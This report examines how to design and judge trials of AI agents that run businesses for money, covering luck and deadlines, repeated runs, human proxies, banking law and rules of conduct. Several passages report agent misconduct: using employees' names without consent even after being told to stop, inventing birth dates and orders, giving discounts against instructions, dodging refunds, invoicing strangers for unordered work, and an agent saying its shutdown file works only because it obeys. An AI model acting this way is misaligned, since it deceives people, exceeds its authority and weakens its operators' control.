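A deadline can also make a skilled agent take more risk. In *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011) describe a gambler who wins 60% of even-money bets and wants to turn $100 into $200. Betting about a tenth of the money each time succeeds 99.99% of the time, but takes about 45 rounds on average. With time for only one round, the gambler has to bet everything, and the chance of success falls to 60%.

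A gambler with no skill would have a 50% chance in that single round, and at most a 50% chance in a longer game at fair odds. The short deadline therefore hides most of the difference between the two.

Being behind schedule has a similar effect. In the household saving model of *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026), households with less time left take more risk to catch up, at least over a middle range of wealth. In *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026), investors who miss the deadline get a reward that depends on how much of the goal they have funded, so those behind schedule still have something to lose.

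### Which businesses fit which limits

The table shows how fast money would have to grow to increase tenfold within the time limits operators have used. The lease on Andon Market is the longest commitment in any of these trials, though it is not a formal deadline.

| Time limit | Trial | Steady growth needed for tenfold | What could plausibly show a profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | Saul and GutCheck | 900% a day | A better offer to existing customers |
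| 72 hours | Seven Bottleneck Labs agents | 115% a day | Digital services that customers pay for in advance |
| 77 hours | MMM-Bench | 105% a day | The same |
| One simulated year | Vending-Bench 2 | 21% a month | Goods that sell quickly from a cheap site |
| Three-year lease | Andon Market | 7% a month | A shop that has to recover its fitting-out costs |

Saul's user-testing campaign had not reached any testers when the 24 hours ended, so even a good campaign would have counted as a loss. With 61 users to sell to, Saul had little chance of earning revenue any other way in a day.

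Claude wrote and delivered a report for a customer within three days in MMM-Bench, but that is too little time to learn much from the first advertisements and run better ones. Payment companies often hold a new seller's first revenue for several days, so an operator who counts only the cash in the bank could miss real sales.

The result of such a short trial depends on the dates. MMM-Bench began on Monday 30 November, so the builders who bought permit reports were at work. According to Andon Labs, four of Claude's 11 sales came from a business called Santa Picked Up, which could hardly have made them in July. Those four sales and one translation brought in only about $44, so the season added little to Claude's revenue, but it could easily decide a ranking by number of sales.

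A year-long test covers every season and gives an agent time to replace a bad supplier. It also lasts long enough for early excitement to fade, as it did at the Stockholm café. If the operator had stopped that trial after two weeks, when PYMNTS reported that business had boomed, they would have overestimated demand for Mona's coffee.

### Clock time and working time

Bottleneck Labs gave each of its seven agents 72 hours of clock time, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of it. Bottleneck Labs reports that the agent running on the model Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight.

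Sleeping can be sensible for an agent that has emailed 20 people at midnight, because it has little to do until they wake up and checking the inbox every minute costs money. But the agent gains nothing from time left unused at the end of a trial, and 40 hours is a long wait when it could be building something else to sell. If it slept because it had no other ideas, that is also a useful finding.

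A limit on clock time measures what the agent achieves in real time, including how well it uses the hours when customers are awake. It favours fast models, because a model that answers in half the time can take twice as many steps. A limit on working time, such as a maximum number of steps or a fixed inference budget, removes this advantage. It also doesn't count the time an agent spends waiting, so an operator could wait months for a result.

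For a test in a real market, clock time is a better limit than hours worked, because rent and wages are due whether or not the agent is running. The operator should still publish the hours each agent worked, since a loss after 70 hours is much stronger evidence of inability than a loss after 20.

In a simulated market, the agent can skip to the next day with almost no wait. A simulated year may take only a few hours of real time, so the result shows little about how the agent would handle a real wait.

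### How often luck alone reaches the target

An agent can succeed by luck even under a deadline too short for most businesses, because a gambler can place enough bets in an afternoon to turn $100,000 into $1 million. To judge a success, a reader needs to know how often an agent with no ability would have achieved the same result.

A no-edge strategy is a way of betting or trading whose expected gain is zero or less. If the gambler starts with W₀, has Wₜ at time t and can never go into debt, then for any multiple c greater than 1:

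P(Wₜ ≥ c × W₀ at some time t) ≤ 1/c

Jean Ville proved this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. For a tenfold gain, c is 10, so the probability is at most 1/10. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) use the same mathematics to treat a gambler's winnings as statistical evidence.

This holds because the gamblers' bets cannot increase their combined money on average. A group of 1,000 such gamblers with $100,000 each, who all stop on reaching $1 million, would start with $100 million between them. If more than 100 of them reached $1 million on average, the winners alone would hold more than $100 million on average. The other gamblers' losses could not offset the excess, because no gambler can have less than zero.

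The gamblers can change their bets at any time and stop when they are ahead. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy, 2025) describes the result as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single fixed date. An operator who ends the trial on the agent's best day therefore can't raise a no-edge gambler's chance above 10%.

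A gambler can reach the limit with one bet by staking the whole $100,000 at fair odds of 9 to 1. The gambler wins with probability 1/10 and finishes with exactly $1 million. A fair bet that pays more than the gambler needs has a lower chance of success. *Proof of Ville's inequality* (Ramdas, 2018) shows this by including the overshoot in the formula. If winners finish with $1.5 million on average, the chance of reaching $1 million is at most 6.7%.

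A series of even-money bets also works. In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Siegrist defines bold play as betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A bold player who starts with $100,000 and keeps winning has $200,000, then $400,000, then $800,000, and next bets only the $200,000 still needed for $1 million. At fair odds, the chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million is again exactly 10%.

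The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are fair or worse. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* (Chen et al.) restates the result for casinos that offer bets at only one set of odds, which covers the 9-to-1 bet. On an American roulette wheel, where red wins 18 times in 38, bold play on red succeeds about 8% of the time.

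A limit on the size of each bet makes the target much harder to reach. Schweinsberg reports in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that if the maximum bet is the target divided by a whole number of three or more, a gambler facing bad odds does best by betting the maximum until close to the target. With a maximum of $10,000, the chance of reaching $1 million on red falls from 8% to about 1 in 20,000.

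At fair odds, limiting each bet to a tenth of the starting capital leaves the gambler's chance of reaching the target at 10%, but the gambler needs 900 bets on average. Ekhad and Zeilberger's example of betting a tenth at a time suggests that such a limit does little harm to a trader with a real edge. An operator who allows trading could therefore cap each position at a tenth of the starting capital.

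### How much evidence a gain provides

Ramdas and colleagues treat a larger multiple as stronger evidence that the gambler has an edge. A tenfold gain corresponds to a 10% risk of mistaking luck for skill. Many researchers accept only a 5% risk, which would require the agent to reach $2 million.

Small profits are very weak evidence of skill. A gambler with $1,000 can find a fair bet with a 99% chance of winning $10 and a 1% chance of losing everything. If MMM-Bench had allowed such bets, a gambler with five businesses and no edge would have had a 95% chance of making $10 on each and finishing first.

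The 10% limit is a worst case. It would overstate the role of luck for an agent that reached $1 million through 14,000 separate lamp sales, because thousands of customers are unlikely to buy by chance. But if the agent picked the lamp on a whim and it became fashionable, all those sales depended on one lucky choice. Reading the transcript can help determine whether the agent had a good reason for its choice.

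### Several runs and fresh money

If k independent agents each have a 10% chance of passing, they all fail with probability 0.9^k, so at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.9^k. The last column of the table shows the multiple the operator would have to require to keep the chance that any agent passes by luck at 10%.

| Number of runs | Chance that at least one reaches tenfold | Multiple needed to keep the chance at 10% |
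| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 19% | 19 |
| 5 | 41% | 48 |
| 7 | 52% | 67 |
| 15 | 79% | 143 |

A group of seven gamblers, the same as the number of agents Bottleneck Labs had, would include at least one winner more than half the time. With fifteen gamblers, one for each business in MMM-Bench, the chance of at least one winner would rise to almost 80%.

Agents' results may not be independent, especially if the agents run on the same model. If they all make the same bet, they win or lose together, and the chance that at least one passes stays at 10%. If ten agents each bet on a different number on a fair ten-number wheel, one of them is certain to win.

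An operator can avoid this problem by adding up the money from every run. If the agent has no edge, the total behaves like the balance of a single gambler with no edge, so it has at most a 10% chance of growing tenfold, however many runs there are and however their bets are related. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run multiplied its money by 11, but its three runs together grew less than fourfold, from $3 million to about $11.3 million.

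Giving a bankrupt agent fresh money has the same effect as starting another run. If the operator replaces the $100,000 each time a gambler loses it, up to a total of seven stakes, the chance of reaching $1 million is again 52%. With no limit on replacements, the gambler is certain to reach $1 million eventually, but the operator has to provide ten stakes on average, which also add up to $1 million.

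Wang, Koolen and Ramdas (2024), in *Testing by betting while borrowing and bargaining*, study how letting a gambler borrow affects the evidence. If the target depends only on the total borrowed, it has to be higher even for gamblers who never borrow. An operator willing to rescue some agents would therefore need a higher target for all of them.

Wang and colleagues also give a rule that raises the target only when the gambler borrows. If an agent is down to $20,000 and the operator adds $80,000, the agent has five times as much money as before, so its target also rises fivefold, from $1 million to $5 million. The increase is large because the agent had already lost 80% of its first stake. After a complete loss, no finite target is high enough, so the operator has to treat the restart as a new attempt.

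### Fixing the number of runs and publishing them all

The operator should fix the number of runs before the first one starts. Otherwise it can stop at the first success and describe the earlier failures as practice. It should then publish every run, including those that crashed, and how much money went into each. It should list a restart with fresh money as a separate run.

These rules don't cover people who never publish. If 100 operators each run one agent with no edge, on average up to ten will reach $1 million, and they are the most likely to announce their results. Operators could register their trials publicly in advance, as medical researchers do, so that readers could see how many trials had started.

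The spread of results matters as much as the best one. Andon Labs reports that in MMM-Bench, Astra's five businesses lost $18, $30, $64, $81 and $254, while Claude's five lost $95, $104, $134, $177 and $503.

Astra lost $113 less than Claude on average, but the standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about $88. Five businesses per model are too few to show that Astra would usually lose less than Claude. Astra's $167 lead over Gemini is more convincing because its standard error is only about $54.

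Claude's five losses do not show that it would nearly always lose money, because an agent that made a profit 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of losing five times in a row.

### What a score has to beat

Doing nothing is the easiest comparison to make, and it would have beaten all fifteen MMM-Bench businesses. But doing nothing can also lose money. In Vending-Bench 2, an idle agent would pay $2 a day, run out of its $500 after 250 days and finish with nothing. An idle manager at Andon Market would still owe rent. If a shop loses $3,000 a month when open and $5,000 when closed, the manager saves $2,000 a month by opening it.

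An existing business may also grow without its manager's help. GutCheck gained five users during Saul's day in charge, but some might have found the app anyway. The number who joined on an ordinary day before the trial would be a better baseline than zero.

Comparing an agent's profit with the return on an index fund, which buys a broad range of shares, matters more in long trials. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 would earn about 59 cents in 77 hours, while $100,000 would grow to about $122,500 over a three-year lease. An agent that started the lease with $100,000 and ended it with $110,000 would have made a profit, but its operator could have earned more by buying the fund. The fund can fall, so the comparison should use its actual return over the same dates.

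A gambler with no edge is the best comparison for a test with a high target. Neither doing nothing nor buying a fund would pass Suleyman's test within six months, but a gambler could pass it up to 10% of the time. An agent that passes one run in ten has therefore done no better than the gambler could. Three passes in ten independent runs would be harder to dismiss as luck, because a gambler would get three or more only about 7% of the time.

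None of these comparisons shows whether the task was reasonable. To find out, the operator needs people to attempt it with the same starting capital, accounts, deadline and rules. If five capable people each started with $1,000 and also lost money in 77 hours, the losses in MMM-Bench would reflect the deadline more than the models' ability. If most of them made a profit, the agents' losses would be much stronger evidence that the agents lacked ability.

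The operator would have to decide whether these people may use AI. Someone choosing between an agent and an employee should allow it, since the employee would probably use AI at work. Someone who wants to know whether agents have caught up with unaided human ability should forbid it. Either way, the operator should count the people's wages as a cost, as it does the agents' inference.

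## Signatures, accounts and other acts done by humans

An AI agent taking a money-earning test needs a person for at least some tasks, which may include signing a lease, opening a bank account or carrying boxes into a shop. This person, called a human proxy, does what the agent cannot or may not do itself. Suleyman left bank accounts, documents and some approvals to proxies.

### Four kinds of act

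The table sorts the acts by the reason for involving a person.

| Kind of act | Examples | Why a person does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | Signing a lease, forming a company | The law needs somebody who can owe the rent |
| Identity | Opening a bank, shop or app-store account | The provider has to know who its customer is |
| Physical | Filling shelves, delivering goods | The agent has no body |
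| Judgement | Approving a purchase, choosing a supplier | The operator wants a check on the agent, or the agent is struggling |

When humans handle legal, identity and physical tasks for an agent, they mostly make up for limits that have little to do with its business ability. Lukas Petersson joked that there is "no API for a coffee maker", meaning software has no way to control one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But a human who makes a judgement for the agent is doing part of the work being tested.

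A single click can combine several kinds of act. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which an agent running an office vending business asked for a card holder to press "Place Your Order" on a $299 Apple Watch. The click took no skill, but it used the person's authority over a company card and gave them a chance to ask whether the business should buy the watch.

### What contract law requires

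An AI agent can make a binding contract in most of the United States, but the contract binds someone other than the agent. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template for state legislatures from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* by the law firm Proskauer.

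Section 14 covers "electronic agents", which are programs that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with an individual. West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* repeats both rules word for word. The drafters had simple cases in mind, such as a bookshop's website accepting an order or a carmaker's computer ordering parts from a supplier's computer.

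The agent is not a party to these contracts. Under the Act, a transaction takes place between "persons", which include individuals, companies, government agencies and other legal or commercial entities. According to the official comments, a program is a tool, and its user is responsible for the results because a tool "has no independent volition". A signature also requires a person who intends to sign. In an automated deal, according to the drafters, that intention comes from the way people program and use the machine.

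When Luna orders candles, the buyer is Andon Labs. If nobody pays, the supplier can sue Andon Labs but could get nothing from Luna, which owns no property.

A party doesn't have to be human. A company can be one because the law allows it to own property and be sued for its debts. Legislators could give AI agents the same status, but this Act doesn't. Its drafters foresaw programs that would "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret "electronic agent" with this in mind. Such a program would act more freely, but still on somebody else's behalf.

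The Act therefore reserves fewer tasks for humans than many operators do. Its drafters considered excluding property deals but found no good reason to, so an agent could in principle put its operator's electronic signature on a lease. However, the Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and a landlord may insist that a person sign on paper, face to face.

In MMM-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. US law would probably have allowed it to accept them. The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treat a click on "I agree" as a signature, and section 14 of the act lets a program form a contract. A website's own terms may still forbid software from signing up.

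### Promises that nobody expected

The US Act leaves mistakes largely to existing law. The newer *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals directly with surprising behaviour by AI systems. UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade-law commission, adopted it in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. It has no force in a country until that country's legislature enacts it.

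Under article 5, a lack of human review does not make a contract invalid. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who is responsible for an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, the actions count as those of the person who used the system to perform them, even when the outcome was unexpected. Article 10 provides that using such a system does not normally excuse anyone from obeying the law.

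Under Article 8, which is optional, the other side can't rely on an agent's action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it.

One of Andon Labs' vending agents announced a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Under article 7, these would be Andon Labs' promises. Under article 8, the customers probably couldn't enforce them, since anyone offered a car for $1 by a vending business should suspect a mistake.

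That protection may weaken as the operator gains experience. Andon Labs reports that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit and gave discounts against instructions. An operator that has seen this many times will find it hard to argue that another reckless discount was unforeseeable.

### Opening a bank account

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a US bank must normally obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before it opens an account, as well as the date of birth if the customer is an individual. For US customers, the identification number is a taxpayer number. The bank must then check enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is.

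An agent can't be a bank's customer because it has no birth date or taxpayer number. The operator can instead form a company for the test to be the customer, and use its articles of incorporation to prove that it exists. If the bank still can't verify the company, it may have to look into the people who control the account, including anyone who can sign for it.

The rule doesn't stop an agent from filling in the form. It also lets a bank open accounts for customers who never visit a branch, and check their details against a credit agency or a public database instead of documents. Even so, Archetype's agent needed a human for the verification documents at Meow.

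An agent could also fill in the form dishonestly. If Gemini 4 Neon made up a birth date on a bank's form, as it did on sign-up forms in MMM-Bench, the bank would have a false record of its customer, and the person named on the account might have to explain it.

### Accounts and cards for agents

The identification rule covers opening an account. After that, the bank's own policy largely determines whether software may move the money, and these policies diverged in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that in a single week in October, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all refused to allow this, though they still let authorized software read balances. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* contrasts these restrictions with the access some smaller banks allow.

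Other companies now sell accounts and cards made for agents. In June, the blockchain company Alchemy announced a virtual Visa card that also gives an agent a form of identity, according to The Block's *Alchemy unveils Visa-powered virtual payment card for AI agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from Ant International that lets agents move money within set permissions.

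Mercury, which provides banking services to start-ups, launched agent cards in August. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, software can fetch the card number and security code and pay without a person present. Only a human can create the card, raise its limit or unfreeze it. The customer is responsible for what the agent buys, as it would be for an employee's purchases on a company card.

These products remove some of the obstacles in earlier trials. An agent with a Mercury card can request the kind of security code that Saul couldn't get, though that system could fail too.

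The cards also give the operator new ways to influence the business. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), a company can restrict a Mercury agent card to particular merchants and types of spending. If the operator allows only three wholesalers, it has made much of the choice of supplier for the agent.

Spending limits can matter as much. Suppose an agent has $100,000 and six months, but its card allows $5,000 a month. It can spend only $30,000 of its starting capital. If the operator raises the limit during the test because the business looks promising, the operator has made an investment decision for the agent. The result is easier to interpret if the limit stays fixed from the start and the operator publishes it with the result.

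Singapore's central bank wants banks to verify an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before it moves any money, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026). The operator would presumably have to set those permissions, so people would still do the work under such a rule, but more of it before the trial starts.

### From HustleGPT to Running Unattended

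In March 2023, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 and told it to make as much money as possible without breaking the law. He named the experiment HustleGPT. GPT-4 could only write text, so Fall promised to follow its instructions. It proposed a website that would earn commission on environmentally friendly products, and Fall set the site up.

Fall described the experiment on Twitter, and some of his readers offered to invest. Within days the project had more than $1,000 in cash, most of it from investors rather than customers.

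Fall had promised only to carry out GPT-4's instructions, but an instruction such as "build a website" leaves many small choices to the person carrying it out. The investors also came through his posts, so somebody with no followers would probably have raised much less with the same instructions.

By 2026, an agent could do most of this work with its own tools. In Running Unattended, a human set up the accounts and card, then stepped back. The agent, Tally, chooses what to sell, sets the price and posts on social media. It runs in scheduled sessions a few times a day and remembers only what it has written in text files. By the end of day 2, it had attracted 24 visitors and spent nothing.

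The human still owns the business and has some control over it. Running Unattended describes a file named STOP that should shut down the agent, Tally, but Tally writes that this works only because it chooses to obey. The $100 on the card and the accounts' restricted access are firmer limits.

The owner could still lose more than the $100, because customers have 14 days to ask for a refund and their contracts are with the owner, not with Tally.

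### The clerk test

To decide whether a proxy affected the result, an operator can imagine replacing that person with a clerk who follows instructions exactly and does nothing else. The person was a permissible proxy if the result would have been the same; otherwise, some of the result is due to that person. Fall fails this test because he told his followers about the business, which a clerk would not have done.

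Suppose an agent compares five shops, chooses one, negotiates the rent and asks a person to sign the lease. The signature counts as acceptable help because a clerk would sign the same lease.

Andon Labs' leases are different because the company signed them without instructions from its agents, then handed the agents the premises. Luna and Mona started with premises already chosen, so their results don't show whether either could have found a good site. PYMNTS reports that when Andon Labs sent Mona the lease, the agent drew up a list of tasks that included registering the food business and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit.

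A signatory may also bring a good credit record. A landlord who accepts an established company might turn away a clerk with no savings, even though signing takes the same skill in both cases. The imaginary clerk should therefore have the real signatory's legal standing and credit, but none of the signatory's business judgement. The operator can count the use of its credit as a free asset and value it at roughly what a commercial guarantor would charge.

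A purchase approval passes the test only if the approver agrees to everything, so blocking the invented $20,000 candle order fails. Some refusals matter much less. One of Andon Labs' vending agents tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing language algorithms because a customer had pretended to have $1 million to spend on them, and a human reviewer stopped the email. A clerk would have sent it, but that probably wouldn't have changed the vending business's final balance.

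An approver can also influence an agent without refusing anything. An agent that expects a person to check its orders may prepare them more carefully or stop checking them itself. The operator can keep this effect the same for every agent by describing the approval process to each one in the same words.

A supplier recommendation fails if the agent acts on it and the new supplier makes a difference, because a clerk volunteers nothing. Asking a person for information can still be acceptable, such as when a clerk telephones three wholesalers from the agent's list and writes down their prices. But nobody can follow the instruction "find me a good wholesaler" exactly, because the person has to decide what "good" means.

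A clerk who follows instructions literally can be dangerous, and would have put Mona's eggs in the high-speed oven. Operators should let staff speak up, and should record any warning as help.

The clerk also needs a fixed response time. In one of Andon Labs' vending businesses, the staff who handled refunds by hand were slow to respond one evening. The agent acting as chief executive wrote that it had waited more than 30 minutes, called the delay a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with practically meaningless notes. Another agent might have waited calmly, but either could lose customers because of a delay it didn't cause. An operator can avoid this by promising every agent an answer within, say, four working hours.

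### When an agent borrows a name

An agent can benefit from using a person's name even when that person does nothing. According to PYMNTS, the agent Mona used an Andon Labs employee's name when writing to alcohol licensing officials, reasoning that they would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same with another employee's name.

The clerk test doesn't detect this, because replacing the two employees with clerks would have changed nothing, and a log of human acts wouldn't detect it either. But an email in a person's name suggests that somebody has read it and will take responsibility for its claims. If the officials did reply faster, the café benefited from using the employees' identities without their consent, and the employees might have had to defend statements they never made.

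Mona could have drafted the email and asked an employee to send it, which would have given the employee a chance to refuse. This would pass the clerk test if the employee sent the email unchanged. Mona could instead have written openly as an AI and accepted a slower reply. That would have shown people planning to use an agent how officials treat one that is honest about being an AI.

Operators should therefore record each use of a person's name as well as each human act. They can also forbid such use in advance. Tally's rules, for instance, do not allow it to pretend that a human is behind the business.

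### Signatories who have to pay

Anyone who is liable for a contract has good reason not to sign it passively, although the clerk test assumes that a signatory can be passive. A person who signs a lease may owe three years of rent. Mercury's customers have to pay for what their agents buy, and under UNCITRAL's Model Law an operator would be bound by its agent's contracts. A sensible signatory would read the document and refuse to sign a bad one. A company director who signed whatever an agent produced might also neglect a duty to the company.

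For small commitments, a spending limit largely answers this objection. The owner of Running Unattended accepted in advance that Tally might waste $100, so they have little reason to inspect each purchase. An operator that can afford to lose $10,000 can do the same with that amount.

Leases are harder because rent is still owed after the agent's money runs out. A three-year lease at $4,000 a month costs $144,000, so an agent with $100,000 could commit its operator to $44,000 more than the agent had. The operator could allow only leases it can end early, or limit the total rent an agent may agree to.

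An operator can also publish its grounds for refusing to sign. If it announces that it will reject any lease above $2,500 a month, every agent can plan around the limit, and a clerk could apply it. But a signatory who rejects a cheaper lease because the street looks too quiet is relying on their own knowledge of shops, and that counts as help.

The objection still holds for commitments too large to limit in this way. An operator that signs a lease that could ruin it has almost certainly judged the business worth the risk, which a clerk could not have done. Any profit from that business is therefore partly evidence of the operator's judgement, even if the operator didn't change the lease.

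### Help the agent pays for

Anthropic published Claudius's instructions from Project Vend with a placeholder instead of the hourly fee for physical work, so readers can't tell how much the fee affected the shop's losses.

The hourly rate charged for human labour can decide whether a shop makes money. Suppose a small shop earns $300 a week before labour and needs five hours of restocking a week. It makes $200 if labour is charged at $20 an hour, and breaks even at $60.

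Charging the agent for human work also changes what it does. An agent that pays by the hour has a reason to combine deliveries and avoid goods that need constant restocking. If the work is free, it can waste people's time without reducing its balance. In Stockholm, Mona missed an ordering deadline and arranged an emergency delivery for 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on his day off. The café's accounts should include his pay for those hours, but they can't measure what losing the day off meant to him.

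Labour also affects how profitable a sale is. Mona sold a customer 300 coffees to give away for $952, or about $3.17 each. If each coffee takes two minutes to make and serve, the baristas need ten hours. At $25 an hour, their labour would cost $250, more than a quarter of the price, before the cost of the coffee.

A fee is most informative when it matches the market price. Claudius's instructions listed only Andon Labs as a provider of physical work. Claudius once hallucinated a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed out that she didn't exist, it threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". In an ordinary market, an agent could find out whether someone else would do the work for less.

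Claudius could also ask Andon Labs questions for free. Restocking, which almost any adult could do, therefore cost more than advice that could have changed the whole business. This gave an agent trying to save money a reason to ask for as much advice as possible.

A good argument for free questions is that an agent that has to pay for each one might guess whether a machine is broken or a product is legal instead of asking. An operator can keep factual answers free and decline to give business advice. The agent behind the $1 Happy Hour asked Andon Labs for "strategic guidance" after estimating that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40, and it ended up cancelling the orders. Under that rule, a clerk could have confirmed the figures but could not have advised it to cancel.

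The clerk test is better suited to people the operator supplies than to advisers the agent finds and hires itself. Suppose the lamp seller finds a product consultant online, checks her references and pays her $2,000 to suggest what to sell. Her recommendation fails the clerk test because a clerk couldn't replace her. But human founders hire consultants too, and the agent had to find a good one and pay her from its own capital. People the operator supplies may give help that no other business could buy at that price.

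But paying the full price doesn't make the consultant's idea the agent's own. In an extreme case, an agent could spend $50,000 on an experienced shopkeeper and leave every decision to her. If the shop made a profit after her salary, the agent would have shown that it could choose a good manager, but not that it could run a shop.

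## Permitted tools and forbidden conduct

Software can replace some of the advice a person might give an agent. In the first month of Project Vend, Claudius sold goods for less than it had paid for them. An accountant could have warned it, but Anthropic changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what each item had cost. The tools an operator permits therefore help determine how much of the job the agent has to do itself.

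### Several changes at once

Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the instructions, the customer records, the browser and the procedure for quoting prices. The shop did better, but the results don't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic credits the pricing procedure in particular and says the research tools also helped a lot.

Anthropic would have needed at least six similar shops to separate the effects of the five changes. One shop would have all five changes, and each of the others would lack a different one. Testing every combination would take 32 shops.

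Even then, the separate effects of a rule and a tool might not add up to their combined effect. A rule to check prices is useless without a way to look them up, and Claudius might rarely have used the browser without such a rule. If the rule and the browser added $200 a week together but nothing separately, removing either one would cost the shop $200 a week. The two losses would add up to $400, twice what the pair contributed.

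The cause matters to anyone who wants to repeat the result. An operator could get much of the gain from an older, cheaper model if the procedure caused most of it. If the model was the main cause, a better one might improve the shop further with no change to the tools.

### The missing payment tool

In phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius better ways to find suppliers but no way to pay them, so that a human would check every purchase. Telling Claudius to ask before buying would have been a weaker safeguard, since it had announced that it would stop offering discount codes and then resumed within days. But without a payment tool, the trial couldn't show how Claudius would spend money unsupervised. A card with a limit of, say, $50 per purchase would have provided some evidence at little risk.

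Bottleneck Labs gave its seven agents far more freedom. With an unlocked computer, a browser and a bank account, an agent can often find a substitute for a missing tool. When Saul's cards failed in the earlier trial, it arranged a bank transfer by email. Withholding a payment tool would therefore have restrained Saul much less than it restrained Claudius.

Giving an agent an unlocked computer also tests skills that have little to do with selling. About 80% of Saul's tool calls were typed commands to its computer. The browser once used up all the available memory, and the computer eventually restarted. Saul lost three of its 24 hours this way, and Bottleneck Labs found no sign that Saul had noticed the memory problem. Anyone considering an agent for an employee's job should count those hours against Saul, because employers expect staff to notice when a computer stops working, but the hours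 are less relevant to whether Saul could sell an app.

### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

The scaffold can change a model's score enough to reverse a ranking. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI 3 with the benchmark's default scaffold, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. OpenAI's scaffold keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. The run with OpenAI's scaffold cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the default.

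A rival model that scored 80% with the default scaffold would beat Astra if both used that scaffold, but lose if Astra used OpenAI's. That loss wouldn't show that the rival is weaker, because it might also improve with a scaffold designed for it.

An operator can therefore compare two models fairly only by running both in the same scaffold or each in its own best scaffold. MMM-Bench, Vending-Bench 2 and Bottleneck Labs' second trial gave all their models the same tools, which is simpler and shows how the models perform with those tools. Using each model's best scaffold is more useful to a company that plans to tune its agent, but the operator then has to put equal effort into each model, for example by allowing each the same number of practice runs.

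Using the same setting for every model can still favour some of them, as the memory limit did in YC-Bench. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when the company lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At Max, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning and had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot more as a result.

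### MMM-Bench's four rules

An agent can use an email account to contact one supplier or thousands of strangers, so an operator also needs rules of conduct. Faisal lists four such rules for MMM-Bench.

| Rule | What it prevents | Honest businesses it excludes or hampers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cold outreach | Spam | Wholesalers and consultants who find clients by writing to them |
| Easy refunds | Keeping the money when a product disappoints | Sellers of personalized or perishable goods, which nobody else will buy |
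| Delivery within 24 hours | Taking money for goods that may never arrive | Makers of goods to order, and many shops that deliver by post |
| An offering that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot | Charging people for answers they could get free | Some translators, editors and CV writers |

The ban on cold outreach probably affected the results most. The agents had to find customers in other ways, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads, so MMM-Bench largely tested how well they could advertise. The same ban would have stopped Saul from writing to Jeffrey Roberts, who gave permission within hours. A limit of ten individually written emails a day would allow such messages but prevent mass mailings. The operator also has to say whether the ban covers suppliers, because an agent's first email to a factory is unsolicited too.

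The refund rule addresses behaviour that Andon Labs had already seen in simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 increased its profits partly by avoiding refunds, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. But the rule is expensive for an honest seller of reports, because a customer can read a report and then ask for the money back.

Under the delivery rule, an agent couldn't take orders for a new product and then have a factory make it, which is close to the business Suleyman described. This restriction matters little in a 77-hour trial, because the factory would rarely finish in time anyway. In a six-month test, however, the lamp seller would need to have lamps in stock before it could take its first order. But the rule does address a real problem, since Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not yet have.

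The chatbot rule is the hardest to apply. Claude's Translated by Tomorrow sold one translation, which many people would now get from a chatbot. The business may have offered something extra, but the rule sets no threshold for how much is enough. Customers also pay for convenience. Someone who could write a CV with a chatbot may still prefer to pay a service that asks the right questions and lays out the page.

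### Emails and invoices to strangers

Bottleneck Labs gave its seven agents one main instruction: "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents sent 2,797 emails, and two agents billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. Quinn billed nearly all of that amount, in invoices of $49 to $599. The agent running on Grok billed the rest, and had also collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from public hiring threads.

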